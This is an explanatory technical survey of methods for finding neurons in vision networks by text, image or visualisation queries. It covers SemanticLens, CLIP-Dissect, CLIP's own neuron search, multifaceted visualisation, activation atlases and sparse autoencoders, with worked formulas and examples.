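In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) represent each neuron by the photographs that activate it most. They run a dataset through the network and keep about 30 top examples per neuron, which was enough for the final embedding to stabilize in their ImageNet experiments.

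They then crop each photograph, because a picture that excites a wheel detector also contains a road and some sky. A method called Concept Relevance Propagation traces the neuron's activation back to the pixels that caused it. The crop leaves out the areas where this attribution is below 1 percent of its highest value. An image encoder $F$ turns every crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. If $E_k$ is the set of crops for neuron $k$, its embedding is

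$$\mathbf{e}_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k} F(x)$$

Averaging weakens whatever appears in only a few crops, such as a leftover patch of sky, and keeps what most of them share.

To search, the user embeds a query as a vector $\mathbf{q}$ and compares it with every $\mathbf{e}_k$ by cosine similarity $s$. Some neurons are fairly similar to any query, so SemanticLens subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty query $\mathbf{e}_0$:

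$$k^* = \arg\max_k \big[\, s(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_k) - s(\mathbf{e}_0,\mathbf{e}_k)\,\big]$$

For a text search, $\mathbf{e}_0$ is the embedding of the same sentence template with the subject left out. The invented figures below show how subtracting $\mathbf{e}_0$ can change the result.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "blue feathers" | **0.31** | 0.29 | 0.27 |
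| Similarity to the empty query | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Difference | 0.11 | **0.17** | 0.12 |

Neuron A has the highest similarity, but most of that similarity is unrelated to feathers. The words "blue feathers" raise Neuron B's similarity the most, so B ranks first and A falls to last.

The query can be a text, a picture or several of either, and the program combines their embeddings into one. Someone looking for green surfaces could enter "a photo of a green car" and "a photo of a green wall" together, so that neither the car nor the wall dominates. An empty sentence is a poor baseline for a picture query. The average embedding of a few hundred unrelated photographs would probably be better, though Dreyer and colleagues specify only a baseline for text queries.

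Indexing the 5,488 output channels in the nine blocks of PyTorch's GoogLeNet would require embedding 164,640 crops, but only once. Each query then requires one new embedding and 5,488 comparisons. At 512 numbers per embedding, a common size, the index occupies about 11 megabytes.

### What the searches found

Dreyer and colleagues tried the search on ResNet50v2, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, using Mobile-CLIP, a small version of CLIP, as the encoder. A search for "person" returned neuron 1216, which responds to hijabs, and neuron 1454, which responds to dark skin. A search for "watermark" returned neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over photographs. The researchers also found neurons for bioluminescence, which few people would expect to find by browsing.

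These selected examples show that the top result can be narrower than the query, but they don't establish how often a search fails. Someone who looked up neuron 1216 expecting a generic human figure would get pictures of headscarves. A search for a common subject can instead match many neurons. The same network has over a hundred neurons related to dogs, so searching for "dog" mostly narrows the network to a long list that the user still has to browse.

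Dreyer and colleagues place a palm-tree neuron, number 1569, in "layer 3". They are probably counting from zero, because in PyTorch's ResNet-50 only the fourth group of blocks, `layer4`, has enough output channels for a neuron with that number.

The embeddings come from the encoder, not from the network under study, so neurons from different networks can be compared directly. Reinbold and Westermann had hoped to make such comparisons by inverting a picture from one network in another. With SemanticLens, if a searcher knows of a suitable neuron in an unavailable network, they can collect its top photographs, embed them, and search an available network using the average embedding. The search may find no close match, even when the two networks have the same design. An ordinary ResNet50 has a single mop-like feature that helps it recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat of long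 white cords, while the more thoroughly trained ResNet50v2 has a feature specific to the dog.

An average is a good summary only if the crops resemble each other. Dreyer and colleagues measure this with a "clarity" score, the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of crops. For $n$ crops it can be computed quickly by scaling each embedding to length 1 and taking the average $\mathbf{m}_k$ of the results:

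$$\mathrm{clarity}_k = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\lVert\mathbf{m}_k\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With 30 crops, an average vector of length 0.8 gives a clarity of 0.63, and one of length 0.5 gives 0.22. In user studies with more than 200 people, the measures of clarity, similarity and mixed meanings correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. A searcher can use clarity to decide which results to open first, since a neuron with low clarity may match the query only because its average falls between unrelated subjects.

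The article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 14 August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute behind the project. The code is public. The online demonstration needs no installation or graphics card, according to the SemanticLens documentation, so it is an easy way to try a few queries before building an index for another network.

### Labels from a word list

*CLIP-Dissect* (ICLR 2023) labels neurons with words. It starts with a word list, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and a set of ordinary pictures, which need no labels. CLIP computes how well each word fits each picture. The program then runs the same pictures through the network being studied and records each neuron's mean activation on each picture. It labels each neuron with the word whose fit across the pictures best matches the neuron's activations.

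The quality of the labels depends heavily on how the program measures this match. Plain cosine similarity works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many pictures that barely excite the neuron. The preferred measure, Soft-WPMI, concentrates on the 100 pictures that excite the neuron most. Let $p(t\mid x_i)$ be the probability CLIP gives word $t$ when it has to choose from the list for picture $x_i$, and let $b_{k,i}$ be the assumed probability that $x_i$ really shows what neuron $k$ detects. The score is

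$$\mathrm{score}(t,k) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + b_{k,i}\,[\,p(t\mid x_i) - 1\,]\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The value of $b_{k,i}$ falls from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. Keeping these values below 1 limits how much a picture that doesn't fit can lower a word's score. If CLIP gives a word a probability of almost zero for the hundredth picture, the word loses $-\ln 0.03$, or about 3.5 points. If $b_{k,i}$ were exactly 1, the loss would have no limit, and a single stray picture could rule out the right word.

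The last term lowers the score of words that fit every neuron. The program estimates $p(t)$ from the top pictures of all the neurons in the layer. The strength of the correction is set by $\lambda$, which is 1 in the main experiments. Suppose a neuron has two top pictures, both with $b = 1$. CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 for each picture and "zebra" 0.3, so the products are 0.25 and 0.09. If $p(t)$ is 0.1 for "animal" and 0.005 for "zebra", the scores are $\ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.92$ and $\ln(0.09/0.005) = 2.89$. "Zebra" becomes the label, although "animal" fits both pictures better.

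The best reported accuracy comes from the last layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for one ImageNet class, so the right answer is known. With the 1,000 class names as the word list and ImageNet's validation pictures as input, *CLIP-Dissect* chose the exact class name for 95 percent of the neurons using Soft-WPMI and 15.9 percent using cosine similarity. With pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images that has no dogs or birds, Soft-WPMI still reached 46.2 percent and gave the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons.

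Few people searching by visual appearance want a class neuron, and neurons in hidden layers have no correct labels to check against. Two evaluators therefore compared labels with each neuron's top ten photographs, for 50 random neurons in each of five layers of two networks. They gave one point for a good label and half a point for a partly good one, and the average was 0.655. The first layer of each network scored above 0.8, while the third group of blocks in ResNet-18 scored only 0.41. In a larger crowdsourced study, labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, but raters were fairly generous, giving even randomly chosen words an average of 2.61.

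None of these tests checked whether the label suits the neuron's feature visualisation. However, labels with a Soft-WPMI score above 0.16 averaged 0.75 with the two evaluators, while the rest averaged 0.53, so a searcher could look through the neurons above this cut-off first. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 took just under four minutes on one graphics card, which is fast enough to repeat with a new word list.

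### Searching the labels

*Visualizing Intermediate Neurons of Convolutional Neural Networks via CLIP-Dissect* (Battikha, Luo and Pandya, 2024) describes a website for searching these labels. The site began as a summer project at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. A user enters a concept, and the site shows matching neurons in ResNet-50 or another available network, with pictures from the Broden dataset.

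Because each neuron has only one stored label, a label search can miss relevant neurons. If "zebra" scores slightly higher than "stripes" for a neuron, a search for "stripes" won't find it. Comparing text embeddings can help. Lily Weng Lab's *Quantitative Evaluations* uses this method to find a neuron in ResNet-50 that could recognise a class missing from the network's training data. The lab embeds the class name and all the neuron descriptions with text encoders, then picks the neuron whose description is closest to the class name. With this method, a search for "stripes" can return a neuron labelled "zebra", provided the encoders give the two words similar embeddings.

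A better solution is to keep the full table of Soft-WPMI scores and rank the neurons for a given word, rather than the words for a given neuron as labelling does. For a fixed word, $\lambda \log p(t)$ is the same for every neuron in a layer, so it doesn't affect the ranking within that layer. The neuron labelled "zebra" will still be near the top of the list for "stripes", because it scored nearly as high for "stripes" as for "zebra". This requires no further runs of the network, because the program has already computed all the scores to choose the labels.

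### Words a network never learned

A neuron can match a word that was not in its network's training data. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) studies CVCL, a model trained on 600,285 video frames from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with 37,500 transcribed utterances by adults speaking to the child. "Rug" was not in the training vocabulary, so searching for it with CVCL's own text encoder would not work.

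Ke and colleagues instead ran *CLIP-Dissect* with a list of 30,427 words, which combined CVCL's vocabulary, 30,000 common English words and the names of 200 kinds of object. This labelled at least one neuron "rug". To check such labels, they took the neuron that best matched a word and showed the network four pictures, one of which contained the object. They counted the picture that activated the neuron most as its answer. The method recognised objects outside CVCL's vocabulary, and it did better than CVCL's original procedure on words within the vocabulary.

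This means a query to an ordinary classifier doesn't have to resemble one of its class names. But a label can fit by chance. Labels covered slightly less than half of the 200 object names in CVCL, more than half in networks trained on broader data, and about 28 percent in a control copy of CVCL with random weights. That copy had learned nothing, so many of its labels must be accidental. With 30,427 words to choose from, some word will fit almost any set of top pictures. A label is a reason to look at a neuron, and a searcher can check with little effort whether the label means anything, as in the four-picture test.

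### Searching CLIP's own neurons

When the network under study is CLIP itself, the search doesn't need a second model. The "zero-shot neuron search" that Goh developed for the 2021 study of CLIP may have worked this way. Goh and colleagues don't explain the tool under that name, but they describe how to calculate which neurons are most relevant to a given text.

CLIP's image side and text side meet in a final comparison. If $\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the last convolutional layer and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding, the match is approximately

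$$\mathrm{match} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}^T\, W\, \mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix of weights. Multiplying $W$ by a text embedding gives one number per image neuron, and the largest numbers belong to the neurons that contribute most to a match with that text. This costs one pass through the text encoder and one matrix multiplication, with no photographs at all.

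The formula ignores where things are in the picture, which Goh and colleagues call a somewhat extreme approximation. They therefore tested it on phrases about emotions. For each result they presented, they artificially raised the top neuron's activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word increased. The results often combine more than one neuron. "Jealous" corresponds mainly to a neuron for success plus one for grumpiness, and "creative" draws partly on a neuron for painting.

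OpenAI lists neurons 75, 587 and 122 in the last layer of CLIP's RN50x4 version as responding to art styles. Someone searching for a style could compute the weights for a phrase such as "a pointillist painting", take the ten neurons with the highest weights, and look up their Lucid pictures in the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, which covers the same layer.

CLIP's image side can also recognize written words in pictures. Goh and colleagues drew words as black text on a white background, ran these pictures through the image side, and recorded the activations. Before comparing two words, they subtracted the average activation over 10,000 English words. Without this step, one pair of words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both pictures showed black letters on white. SemanticLens subtracts its empty query for a similar reason.

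### Matching against stored visualisations

Photographs and words represent what a neuron detects only indirectly, but the person searching often has a feature visualisation and wants the neuron whose visualisation looks the same. The most direct index for this task stores the visualisations themselves. A catalogue such as Devkar's already links 5,804 of them to identifiers, so the only remaining step is to compute a compact description of each.

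If the picture may be a copy of a file in the catalogue, the first step is to look for that file. A checksum finds it only if the two files are identical to the last byte, so saving the picture again in another format is enough to defeat it. A difference hash is more tolerant. It shrinks the picture to a grey grid 9 pixels wide and 8 high, then records for each pair of horizontal neighbours which one is brighter. This gives 64 bits. To compare two pictures, the program counts the bits that differ:

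$$D(P,V_k) = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \big|\,b_j(P) - b_j(V_k)\,\big|$$

Resizing a picture or compressing it again usually changes few bits. If the bits of unrelated pictures were random and independent, two such pictures would differ in ten bits or fewer only about once in 100 million comparisons, so a match that close among 5,804 pictures would almost certainly be the right file. Real pictures share features, which makes false matches more likely than this estimate, but the searcher can check a match by looking at it.

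This kind of hash can work poorly on feature visualisations. In a 224-pixel image, each cell of the small grid covers about 25 by 28 pixels. Many channels in early layers produce a smaller motif repeated across the frame, so the cells come out nearly the same grey, and slight compression errors can change which of them is brighter. A grid of 33 by 32 pixels gives 1,024 bits and cells about 7 pixels wide, which preserves more of the pattern. Even with the finer grid, cropping or mirroring shifts the pattern into different cells, so a searcher who suspects either should hash several versions of the query.

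No hash of this kind will match a new rendering of the same channel, because a different random start puts the motifs in different places. That calls for a description that depends less on position, such as an embedding. The program embeds the query and every stored visualisation with the same image encoder and ranks them by cosine similarity. However, all feature visualisations share an artificial look that hardly occurs in photographs, and this may make them all seem similar to the encoder. Subtracting the average embedding $\mathbf{m}$ of the whole catalogue removes most of what they share:

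$$k^* = \arg\max_k \; s\big(F(P)-\mathbf{m},\; F(V_k)-\mathbf{m}\big)$$

Suppose the embeddings have only three numbers, and the first is always 3 because it measures the artificial look. The query is (3, 1, 0), and two stored pictures are (3, 0.8, 0.6) and (3, 0, 1). Their similarities to the query are 0.98 and 0.90, so both seem to match well. If $\mathbf{m}$ is (3, 0, 0), subtracting it from all three embeddings changes the similarities to 0.80 and 0, because only the first picture has anything in common with the query apart from looking artificial.

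An embedding from CLIP mostly captures subject matter. For texture, a better description is the Gram matrix, which style-transfer programs use to copy the texture of one picture onto another. It records which channels of a network are active together, averaged over all $N$ positions of a layer:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p a_i(p)\,a_j(p)$$

Here $a_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. Moving the feathers around the frame barely changes $G$. A colour histogram counts the pixels in each range of colours, so it describes the palette and also changes little when the feathers move.

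| Stored description | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | An identical file | The same picture saved again |
| Difference hash | A resized or recompressed copy | Crops, mirror images, new renderings |
| Colour histogram | A similar palette | The same motif in other colours |
| Gram matrix | A similar texture anywhere in the frame | How the parts are arranged |
| CLIP embedding | A similar subject | Details that captions rarely mention |

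One can easily measure how well such an index works by rendering 100 channels again with new random starts, using each result as a query, and counting how often the right channel comes first or in the top ten. Repeating the test with different settings would show how much accuracy drops when the searcher doesn't know the settings behind a picture.

Some existing tools do part of this job. SemanticLens accepts a picture as a query but compares it with photographic crops. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) lets the user highlight any region of a picture and searches a collection of images for similar regions. It takes the activations of a chosen layer inside the highlighted region and slides this block across the activation maps of every image, computing the cosine similarity at each position. It returns images rather than neurons, but if the collection consisted of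 stored visualisations, each result would come with its neuron's identifier. Since the block keeps its spatial arrangement, the search would also take some account of composition, which the Gram matrix ignores.

Their experiments also show a risk in using an ImageNet classifier as the encoder. A ResNet-50 found other mosques when the query was an ordinary photograph of a mosque, but it failed when the query was a sketch of one, and the similarities were much lower. A feature visualisation differs from an ordinary photograph at least as much as a sketch does. This matters more when a photograph is used to search stored renderings than when the query is also a rendering, because the encoder may distort renderings in similar ways.

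### What photographs and object words leave out

Dreyer and colleagues chose photographs over optimised pictures because optimised pictures often lie outside the range of images that a network saw in training. This suits an audit of how a network handles real data, but it limits searches by visual appearance. The index describes the subjects of the photographs that excite a neuron, while the neuron may respond to only one visual property of those subjects. For example, zebras and pedestrian crossings can excite the same stripe detector. CLIP places the zebra photographs near other animals and the crossing photographs near other streets, so the average of their embeddings may not be particularly close to "stripes".

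*CLIP-Dissect* has well-documented failures of this sort in early layers. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it labeled a neuron that probably detects blue "underwater" and a probable stripe detector "zebra". It completely missed the function of a third neuron, which responds to white backgrounds, because backgrounds have little effect on CLIP's output. Several neurons in an early layer of ResNet-50 that respond to blue or green areas have the label "snorkeling".

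Both methods lose composition earlier in the process. *CLIP-Dissect* keeps only the mean of each activation map, so a neuron that responds to a bright centre with a dark border is represented by one number per picture. SemanticLens crops away much of the surrounding frame and then averages what remains. Neither index is likely to distinguish a neuron that produces one large spiral from one that fills the frame with small spirals.

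The word list is easier to improve, since it is a plain text file. Most of the 20,000 common words name things, actions or abstractions, so an artist could add terms such as "pointillist", "lattice" and "iridescent". *CLIP-Dissect* can also combine words, but to save time it tried only pairs from the 100 best single words for each neuron. It would test "blue feather" only if both words were on that shortlist. A new word helps only if CLIP reliably associates it with a visual appearance. SemanticLens accepts whole phrases instead of searching from a fixed list, but it depends on the encoder in the same way.

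Writing in a picture can also mislead CLIP. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua, the probability CLIP gave to "pizza" rose to 83.7 percent and the probability it gave to "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5 to 1.5 percent. A screenshot of a feature visualisation often includes a layer name, a caption or a watermark, so searching with an uncropped one may return neurons that match the text.

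Specialised subjects need an encoder trained on similar images. To search a network that diagnoses skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues replaced ordinary CLIP with a version trained on pictures of skin lesions. Microscope images and star charts would also need their own encoders, because everyday captions are of little help with them.

*CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate neuron descriptions, raises the more general objection that CLIP is itself hard to interpret. When a search returns an odd result, the cause could be the neuron, its top photographs or the way CLIP encodes them. For picture queries, the searcher can try again with an encoder that was trained without captions, such as DINOv2, which Dreyer and colleagues also used to measure how similar neurons are. If a neuron ranks high with both encoders, a quirk in one of them is less likely to be the reason.

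## When a look belongs to no single neuron, or to many

A catalogue usually has one picture for each neuron, and a search returns the neuron whose picture fits best. But a neuron often has several looks, and more than one neuron often contributes to the same look. A search can therefore miss the right neuron because its picture shows a different look, or return a neuron that supplies only part of the look.

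### One neuron with several looks

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune studied a network very similar to AlexNet in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). That network's output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park, which share hardly any shapes or colours. Nguyen and colleagues call each type of picture a facet. Ordinary feature visualisation makes one picture per neuron, and that picture can mix fragments of several facets.

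Rendering the neuron again from new random noise is not a reliable way to find the other facets, because earlier researchers who tried this usually got the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues instead choose the starting image:

1. They run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. They compress each list to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a flat map where similar photographs lie close together.
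3. They divide the map into ten clusters.
4. In each cluster, they average the 15 photographs nearest the centre.
5. They start the optimisation from that blurred average.

The bell pepper neuron yields separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, and the grocery store neuron yields pictures of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front. For neurons inside the network, the procedure starts from the 1,000 validation images that excite the neuron most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation, pose and colour, and in deeper layers in the number and kind of objects. A single picture per neuron is therefore more useful for finding a simple texture than for finding an object.

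Someone browsing for shop fronts would skip the grocery store neuron if its only picture showed apples. But adding ten facets for each of the 5,804 neurons in Devkar's catalogue would give 58,040 pictures, which take more than 32 hours to view at two seconds each. An embedding index handles the extra pictures more easily. SemanticLens averages the embeddings of all a neuron's crops, which places the grocery store neuron somewhere between fruit and buildings. One could instead store an embedding $\mathbf{e}_{k,f}$ for each cluster $f$ of neuron $k$ and keep only the best match with the query $\mathbf{q}$:

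$$\mathrm{score}_k = \max_f \; s(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_{k,f})$$

Suppose a grocery store neuron has two facets, produce at (1, 0) and shop fronts at (0, 1), and the query is also (0, 1). The average of the two facets has a similarity of 0.71 to the query, so a neuron for ordinary buildings at (0.6, 0.8) ranks higher, with 0.80. If the facets are kept separate, the grocery store neuron scores 1 and ranks first. Devkar's ten photographs per neuron are too few for this kind of clustering, but the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has up to 100 per neuron.

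Researchers choose the number of clusters by hand, and Nguyen and colleagues regard finding the true number of facets as an open problem. The starting image doesn't always determine the result. For one hidden neuron, the optimisation turned both a white photocopier and a truck into what looked like a yellow dog.

Facet pictures can also mislead a search that ranks neurons by response. For two of the grocery store pictures, the network's top labels are "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. A searcher who fed either picture back into the network and took the output neuron with the strongest response would pick the wrong one.

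### One neuron for unrelated things

Fruit and shop fronts at least belong to the same idea. In a deeper layer, Nguyen and colleagues found a neuron whose picture seems to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top photographs also include whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe it best, although they could not rule out that it mixes several concepts. Other neurons respond to subjects with no obvious connection.

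Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, examined such neurons in versions of CLIP built on a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects the information for the output. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the layers that alternate with them contain neurons that process each token separately. Each neuron uses the same weights for every patch, so it corresponds to a channel in a convolutional network.

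A neuron's direct contribution to CLIP's output is close to constant, so it reveals little. Removing the neuron reveals little too, because other neurons make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore follow the path from the neuron through the later attention layers to the output. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and picture $I$, this second-order effect is

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \Big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\, a_i^{l',h}(I)\Big)\Big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\Big)$$

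Here $p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ in layer $l'$ gives that token when it updates the class token. The second bracket contains only fixed weights: the neuron's output weights, the head's matrix and the final projection $P$.

Researchers measured how much these effects matter by replacing them with their averages and testing how well CLIP still classified ImageNet photographs. In a 12-layer version, the effects in layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of images. Accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers averaged out the effect for the 100 images where it was largest, but barely changed when they did so for the images where it was not significant.

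Describing a neuron from a small photograph collection can miss some of what it responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to cars and ships, and ships appear in 0.2 percent of photographs. A random set of 500 photographs has about a 37 percent chance of containing no ships, in which case the neuron would seem to respond only to cars.

Each neuron's effect can be approximated by its own single direction in the space that CLIP uses for both pictures and text. In layer 9, this direction explains only about 48 percent of the variation in the effects, but replacing the full effect with it barely changed accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues approximate the direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings, chosen from a pool such as the 30,000 most common English words. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the four leading words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top images show both cars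 and boats. Four words are a rough summary, since the approximations needed 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original accuracy.

To test whether such overlaps affect CLIP's decisions, the researchers used them to generate misleading pictures from words linked to neurons that matter for telling two classes apart. For dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 pictures in 100 fooled the classifier, against 0.3 with words from random neurons. For ships and trucks, the figures were 5.7 and 0. Most pictures failed to fool the classifier, but the difference from random neurons is good evidence that the overlaps are real.

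A search for "yacht" could correctly return neuron 2914 even if the neuron's feature visualisation looks like a car. The searcher would then probably discard the neuron as a mistake. Starting the optimisation from an average of boat photographs, as is done for facets, makes the visualisation more likely to show a boat.

### Splitting a neuron by attention head

A follow-up paper, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025), divides neurons into smaller parts. It uses versions of CLIP built on a ResNet, where the last convolutional layer feeds a pooling step with many attention heads (48 in the main model). Each neuron's contribution to the output is a sum over these heads, so each neuron in the main model gives 48 neuron-head pairs.

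A single direction describes a neuron-head pair much better than a whole neuron. Replacing every pair's contribution with a single direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7 percent, while doing the same for whole neurons reduced it to 66.9 percent. Pairs can also be more specific than neurons. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, while its pair with head 21 contributes most for clothing with butterflies on it.

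Someone who wants butterfly-patterned fabric would prefer that pair, but a text search is unlikely to single it out because its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", and its automatic description doesn't mention clothes. Bu and Gandelsman found such cases by comparing top images, using ChatGPT for the first round. Many pairs are still polysemantic, and the method covers only the last layer.

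The usual channel objective can't distinguish the 48 pairs either. It gives the same picture for each, because they share the neuron's activation and differ only in how the heads use it. Rendering a single pair would require maximising that pair's contribution to the output.

### Many neurons with the same look

The reverse problem is that many neurons can represent the same concept. Gandelsman and colleagues state that CLIP stores most information redundantly in this way. When they averaged out the total effect of all the neurons in layer 9, accuracy fell to 52.3 percent, but it fell to 29.6 percent when they averaged out only the second-order effects. They attribute the smaller drop in the first case to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for what is missing.

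Convolutional networks also have near-duplicate channels, such as GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors. If five channels produce nearly the same picture, a rendering's random starting point can change it more than the choice of channel does, so the top search result is right about one time in five. An artist can use any of the five, but a researcher tracing a rendering to its channel should report the whole group unless a further test separates them.

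One way to find such a group is to run a few thousand photographs through the network and correlate the responses of the shortlisted channels. Two channels with a correlation near 1 are practically interchangeable on photographs. Their renderings still need checking, because a fur detector and an ear detector can appear identical if the photographs always show fur and ears together.

### Looks that need a combination

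Sometimes a network represents a look clearly even though no single channel does. Suppose a layer has two channels. Ships cause the activations (1, 1) and cars cause (1, −1), so channel 1 responds equally to both. The direction (1, 1), which adds the two channels, gives 2 for ships and 0 for cars. A catalogue of single channels would not include that direction.

Inverse feature visualisation can return a combination of neurons for a suitable picture, but it doesn't provide a catalogue to browse. Listing every mixture of 512 channels is impossible, so Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, collected the mixtures that photographs produce. They compare single neurons to letters and common combinations to words.

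To build an atlas for a layer of InceptionV1, they ran one million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the activations at one random position in each. This gave a million vectors, each with one number per channel. They used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell and made a feature visualisation for every average $\mathbf{v}$. The objective had a cosine term, like the one in Reinbold and Westermann's main tests.

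An atlas suits visual search because neighbouring cells look alike. In the atlas for layer 4c, animal heads are at the top left, with fur, legs and bare ground below them, and the ground gradually turns into beaches and water. Fruit is sorted mostly by colour. A searcher can go to the right region and compare small variations there, which a list ordered by channel number doesn't allow.

A matching cell gives a target vector instead of a channel number. To see whether one channel dominates it, the searcher can subtract the layer's average activations and count the channels that effectively contribute:

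$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k v_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k v_k^4}$$

A vector with one nonzero entry gives 1, one with ten equal entries gives 10, and (0.8, 0.6) gives about 1.9. If the result is close to 1, the strongest channel is worth rendering alone, but at 30, no single channel is likely to reproduce the look.

An atlas built from ImageNet has no cell for a look that never occurs there, and a DeepDream picture may cause combinations of activations that no photograph does. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough, so someone interested in paintings could build an atlas from a collection of them. Rare looks can still disappear when the vectors in a cell are averaged. If a cell contains 990 vectors from fur and 10 from feathers, its picture will show fur. The grid size and the UMAP settings also affect the result, and a feature can appear in different places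 in different layers' atlases.

Some combinations of neurons also represent two subjects. One picture in the atlas represents both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's label changed to "great white shark". Such overlap is a bigger problem for searches by name than for searches by appearance, because the two subjects share the look that the searcher is trying to match.

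### Sparse autoencoders

An atlas shows common mixtures but doesn't separate them into parts. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by learning a large set of directions, usually called features, and describing each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people can interpret vision models, uses these features instead of neurons because neurons can be polysemantic.

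Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard form. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector of one image patch, the autoencoder computes a strength for every feature and then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

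The direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ is column $j$ of the decoder's weight matrix. Training reduces the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The penalty keeps most strengths at zero. In the two-channel example, a successful autoencoder would learn one feature for ships and another for cars, although channel 1 responds to both. Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 features for a version of CLIP whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. Looking at one picture per feature would take more than 13 hours.

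In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measured whether the images that activate an autoencoder feature are more alike than those that activate an original unit. Their score averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature or unit strongly. In each part of CLIP they tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units, and the best reached 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

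That gap probably overstates the improvement. The score rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1, which puts an original unit that takes both positive and negative values near the middle of that range for most images. Suppose 16 images out of 1,000 are identical, the rest are unrelated to them and to each other, and a unit's activation is 1 for the 16. The unit scores 1 if its activation is 0 for the other images, but less than 0.001 if it is 0.5 for them, even though its top 16 images are the same in both cases.

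A test with people supports the score better. Pach and colleagues asked 71 participants 1,000 questions in total. For each question, participants saw the top 16 images for each of two units and judged which set was more alike. The majority agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement rose from 56 percent for pairs with nearly equal scores to 94 percent for pairs with the largest differences.

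Adding features does not always help a searcher. Typical scores rose until the autoencoder had four times as many features as the layer has units, then fell. At 64 times, they were lower than with no extra features, although the number of clean features was still growing. The widest autoencoders therefore contain more clean features but also many more poor ones.

The reconstruction also loses information. With at most 20 active features per image, it explained 66.8 percent of the variation in the activations, so a look that depends on the remaining third may have no feature. Allowing only one active feature per image gave higher scores but lowered that figure to 31.3 percent.

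### Looking up a feature from part of a picture

Tools for this kind of search do exist. Stevens and colleagues let a user highlight patches of a picture. Their program computes the feature strengths for each highlighted patch, adds them up, selects the strongest features and shows existing images that activate those features most. For a highlighted region $R$, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \sum_{p\in R} z_j(p)$$

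Like any raw ranking, this one favours features that are active almost everywhere, unless the searcher divides each score by the feature's usual value. The code is available as *saev*, a package for training sparse autoencoders on vision transformers, with interactive demonstrations.

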